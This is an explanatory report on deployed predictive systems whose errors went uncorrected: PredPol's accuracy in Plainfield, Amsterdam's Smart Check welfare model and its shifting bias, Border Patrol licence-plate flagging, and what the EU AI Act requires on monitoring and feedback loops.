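| Oakland stops | Residents and their lawyers | The police department, under a federal court | Policies, training and the stop form |

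The people who noticed a problem generally lacked the authority to fix it. Passengers knew that inspectors had searched them and found nothing, but only Customs held the records that could show a pattern. Obermeyer and colleagues identified a better target but could not put it into the company's product. Customs moved fastest, perhaps because one official could order new rules at every airport and was facing lawsuits and a congressional hearing.

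None of these corrections happened automatically. Customs had recorded the results of its searches for years and had run random checks since 1995, but its criteria changed only after people outside the airports demanded it. Retraining the health-care score to predict costs would not have corrected it, because it already predicted costs accurately.

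## Deployed systems that feedback did not correct

Unlike the Customs Service, three other institutions did not use outcomes to correct how they made decisions. In Plainfield, New Jersey, journalists compared a model's predictions with reported crimes after the police had stopped using the model. Amsterdam tested a welfare model carefully, found signs of bias in live use and abandoned the model without establishing the cause. The US Border Patrol publishes no figures on how often its suspicions about drivers are right.

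### Plainfield's 23,631 predictions

PredPol, the program whose feedback loops researchers had simulated with Oakland's records, was renamed Geolitica in 2021. Plainfield, a city of about 54,000 people, paid $20,500 for its first year of using the program and $15,500 for a second. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares the program's predictions for February to December 2018 with the crimes reported to the city's police.

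The comparison had to account for patrols, because when an officer visits a predicted location and no crime follows, either the prediction was wrong or the visit deterred someone. Of the 38 police departments whose predictions the journalists had found on an unsecured server, only Plainfield supplied enough patrol data to distinguish these explanations. Its officers had visited just 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. The Markup excluded the visited locations. This made the test unusually clean, because predictions that officers ignore can neither prevent crimes nor lead officers to discover more of them.

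A prediction counted as correct if the predicted type of crime took place in the predicted box during the predicted police shift, which lasted a little over 11 hours. The journalists enlarged the boxes from 500 feet on each side to 600 to allow for imprecise addresses.

| Type of crime | Predictions | Share that matched a reported crime | Crimes reported | Crimes that a prediction matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
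| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | under 0.5% | 336 | 34 (10%) |

The match rates understate how well the program found crime, because it made 80 predictions a day in a city with about one relevant crime a day. If each crime could match only one prediction, even a perfect program would have had a match rate of 1.4%. The last column is a better measure, though the low match rate still matters to an officer deciding whether a box is worth a visit.

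The Markup describes the program as slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That may be too harsh for robberies and assaults. Plainfield covers about six square miles, so the boxes for these crimes would have covered roughly 2% of the city at any one time, yet 14% of the crimes happened inside them. For burglary, the figures are about 3% and 7%. But random guessing is a weak baseline, because crime clusters in a few places and officers usually know where they are. Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many of her officers thought they could make similar predictions themselves. The Plainfield data can't show whether the program would have predicted crime better than officers.

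The comparison also cannot reveal a biased target, because the journalists tested the program against reported crimes, the same kind of data it had learned from. A program that neglected districts where victims rarely call the police, as the one in the Bogotá simulation did, would lose little accuracy on this test.

The police don't seem to have made even this limited comparison. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) quotes Captain David Guarino, who said the department had hardly used the program, if at all, and got rid of it for that reason. He also mentioned concerns about accuracy, but the article describes no systematic check by the department. PredPol's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who said a robbery had taken place ten feet from a prediction, an incident Guarino did not know about. With 34 matched crimes in 297 days, the program would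 have produced a success like this about every nine days, often enough that people who didn't count the failures could think it worked.

The result came too late to improve the program. PredPol's owner was about to shut down, and SoundThinking, which was taking over its customers, said it had not bought the code that made the predictions.

### How Amsterdam adjusted its welfare model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, describes Smart Check, a model the city developed to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate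 fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that depended on staff judgement. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender or nationality.

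Officials then had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row, but harder on Dutch applicants by the outcome test in the third, because flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The two measures can disagree because the groups had different base rates in the labels. The published figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others were labeled investigation-worthy. Nobody could tell from these data how much of that gap came from the applicants and how much from the staff who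 had judged them. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

In a trial on applications from 2021 and 2022, which had no consequences for the applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few institutions do before they deploy a model. The caseworkers erred in the opposite direction and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

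To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 are labelled investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 are. A standard version of the method counts each labelled Western applicant as 1.25 cases and each labelled non-Western applicant as 0.83. For applicants without the label, it uses 0.83 for Western and 1.25 for non-Western. The weighted rate is then 50% in both groups. This method doesn't test whether any label was right, so it can't repair a faulty target.

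After the adjustment, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at nearly the same rate on the old applications, and it seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had adjusted only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the adjustment widened an existing gap between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not examined.

### What the live pilot found

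In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the adjusted model. The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was barely better than the caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

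The city's own account is more favourable. According to its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The published accounts don't resolve this conflict. They also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model. If caseworkers did not, the city could compare the model only with their results from earlier periods, when the applicants may have been different.

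The pilot was small enough that "inconclusive" is a plausible verdict on the bias. If it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 98 wrongly flagged women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven.

The makeup of the training data can explain the rise in investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data will overestimate risk among ordinary applicants, so too many will exceed its threshold. Lighthouse Reports says the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

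### Why Amsterdam detected a fault but did not correct it

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city could not rule out discrimination with certainty, which was a condition for continuing. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had recommended ending the project earlier that month, and a council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed it since March 2022. The project manager, Paul de Koning, would have liked about 12 more months of testing. The city council later backed the decision to stop.

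Without the pilot, the city might have relied on the reassuring results from old applications. But officials did not find out why the bias had reversed or replace "investigation-worthy" with a better target. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the journalists that this was "a bit like no decision".

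Stopping was still defensible, because more testing would have exposed more applicants to needless investigations, and de Zwart argued that further adjustments could leave hidden biases against smaller groups, such as migrant women. The city estimates that it had already spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. But it did not use its results to correct the caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

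The public record has also not been fully corrected. The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff, as the city believed before the pilot.

### Drivers flagged by the US Border Patrol

The Border Patrol photographs licence plates across much of the United States, and an algorithm flags vehicles whose routes look suspicious. Tau and Burke (2025), in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, report that a short trip to the border region can be enough to get a vehicle flagged. Agents may then ask local police to stop the car. To justify the stop, the police look for a traffic violation, such as speeding or an air freshener that blocks the view, and they often search the vehicle.

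No published figure shows how often these stops find anything. Tau and Burke collected three conflicting impressions. A former agent in California said the program found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. A Texas deputy said "nine times out of 10, this is what happens" after a roadside stop of more than an hour in which a search of businessman Alek Schott's car found nothing. Schott is suing, and his lawyers read the remark as an admission that most searches fail.

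In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that Border Patrol units in the program analyse people's financial activity as well as their travel, and pass tips to local police. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes one such tip, which led the Montana Highway Patrol to stop a man in May. Officers charged him with driving under the influence, and authorities later added a charge of possessing marijuana with intent to distribute.

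Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, says that plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that federal law, the constitution and a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework" govern their use. It says it does not discuss operational details for reasons of national security, and in a dispute over public records it argued that disclosure would help people avoid detection. That is a good reason to keep camera locations secret but a poor one to withhold yearly totals of stops and finds, which would not help a smuggler choose a road. CBP's predecessor, the Customs Service, published such totals for its airport searches.

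### What an outsider can infer without a hit rate

In the known cases, some flagged drivers were carrying nothing illegal, and at least one tip was followed by a drug charge. These cases don't show how common either result is, because the outcome of a stop affects whether it becomes public. Suppose police make 1,000 flagged stops and find contraband in 100. If prosecutors bring charges in 60 of those and five of the other 900 drivers sue, the court files will show contraband in 60 of 65 cases, or 92%, although the true hit rate was 10%.

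There is some reason to doubt the highest claim, an 85% hit rate. If one driver in 1,000 carries contraband, a travel pattern can have that hit rate only if it is about 5,700 times as common among smugglers as among other drivers. Even a 10% hit rate would require it to be about 110 times as common. Short trips to the border are unlikely to be that distinctive. But the claim isn't impossible, because agents may combine the pattern with intelligence about a driver, and the former agent may have counted only his best cases.

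An auditor couldn't use local police records to calculate the algorithm's hit rate or compare it between groups, because these stops are designed to hide their origin. If an officer writes down "speeding", the auditor can't tell a flagged driver from an ordinary speeder. CBP could calculate hit rates if its agents log each tip and its outcome, but the agency has not said whether they do. If they don't, CBP can't learn from the program's mistakes either, because its agents would hear about the large seizures and could easily forget the drivers whom police let go.

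Even a published hit rate would mean little without random checks to compare it with, like those that Customs made at airports.

### What the EU AI Act requires

None of these institutions had a specific legal duty to check for feedback loops. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, creates such a duty for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits, so a model like Smart Check would probably qualify. The Act's list of police uses mostly concerns predictions about individuals, so a program that predicts only places, as PredPol did, may fall outside it.

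If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its developers to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, or reduce that risk as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any feedback loop that remains. In the stops example, the supplier could not let the model retrain on violations found by the department's patrols without addressing this risk.

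Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to monitor it and report serious risks to the provider.

Monitoring for bias often requires data that institutions prefer not to hold, as the IRS researchers found when they had to estimate taxpayers' race from names and addresses. Article 10 therefore allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do this only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias or no longer need to keep them.

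The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems they were already using. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the duties to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefit screening. If the EU's legislators did not adopt the delay in time, the duties have applied to new systems since August 2026.

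### Does a duty to monitor include a duty to change the target?

A provider could obey the EU AI Act's monitoring rules and still keep a bad target. Article 72 requires providers to check whether a system still meets the Act's requirements. One of these is a suitable level of accuracy, which the provider reports using measures it has declared. The health-care score that predicted patients' costs would do well on such a test because its cost predictions were accurate. The rule on feedback loops would not catch the problem either if the developer trained the score once and never retrained it. No article requires a target to match what patients or applicants need.

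Defenders of the Act can point to other provisions. Article 10 requires providers to state what they assume their data measure and to look for biases that could lead to discrimination. A provider that uses cost as a proxy for illness would have to write down that assumption, and a regulator could then challenge it. Article 9 requires providers to keep reassessing risks to people's rights based on monitoring results. Article 20 requires a provider to correct, withdraw or disable a system that no longer complies. Under Article 82, authorities can demand action even on a compliant system if it endangers fundamental rights.

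This reply shows that the law can be used against a bad target, but only after someone has measured a different outcome, as researchers did for the health-care score. A provider can also satisfy Article 20 by withdrawing its system, as Amsterdam did voluntarily. The Act would not then cover the decisions of the caseworkers who take over, because it regulates only AI systems.
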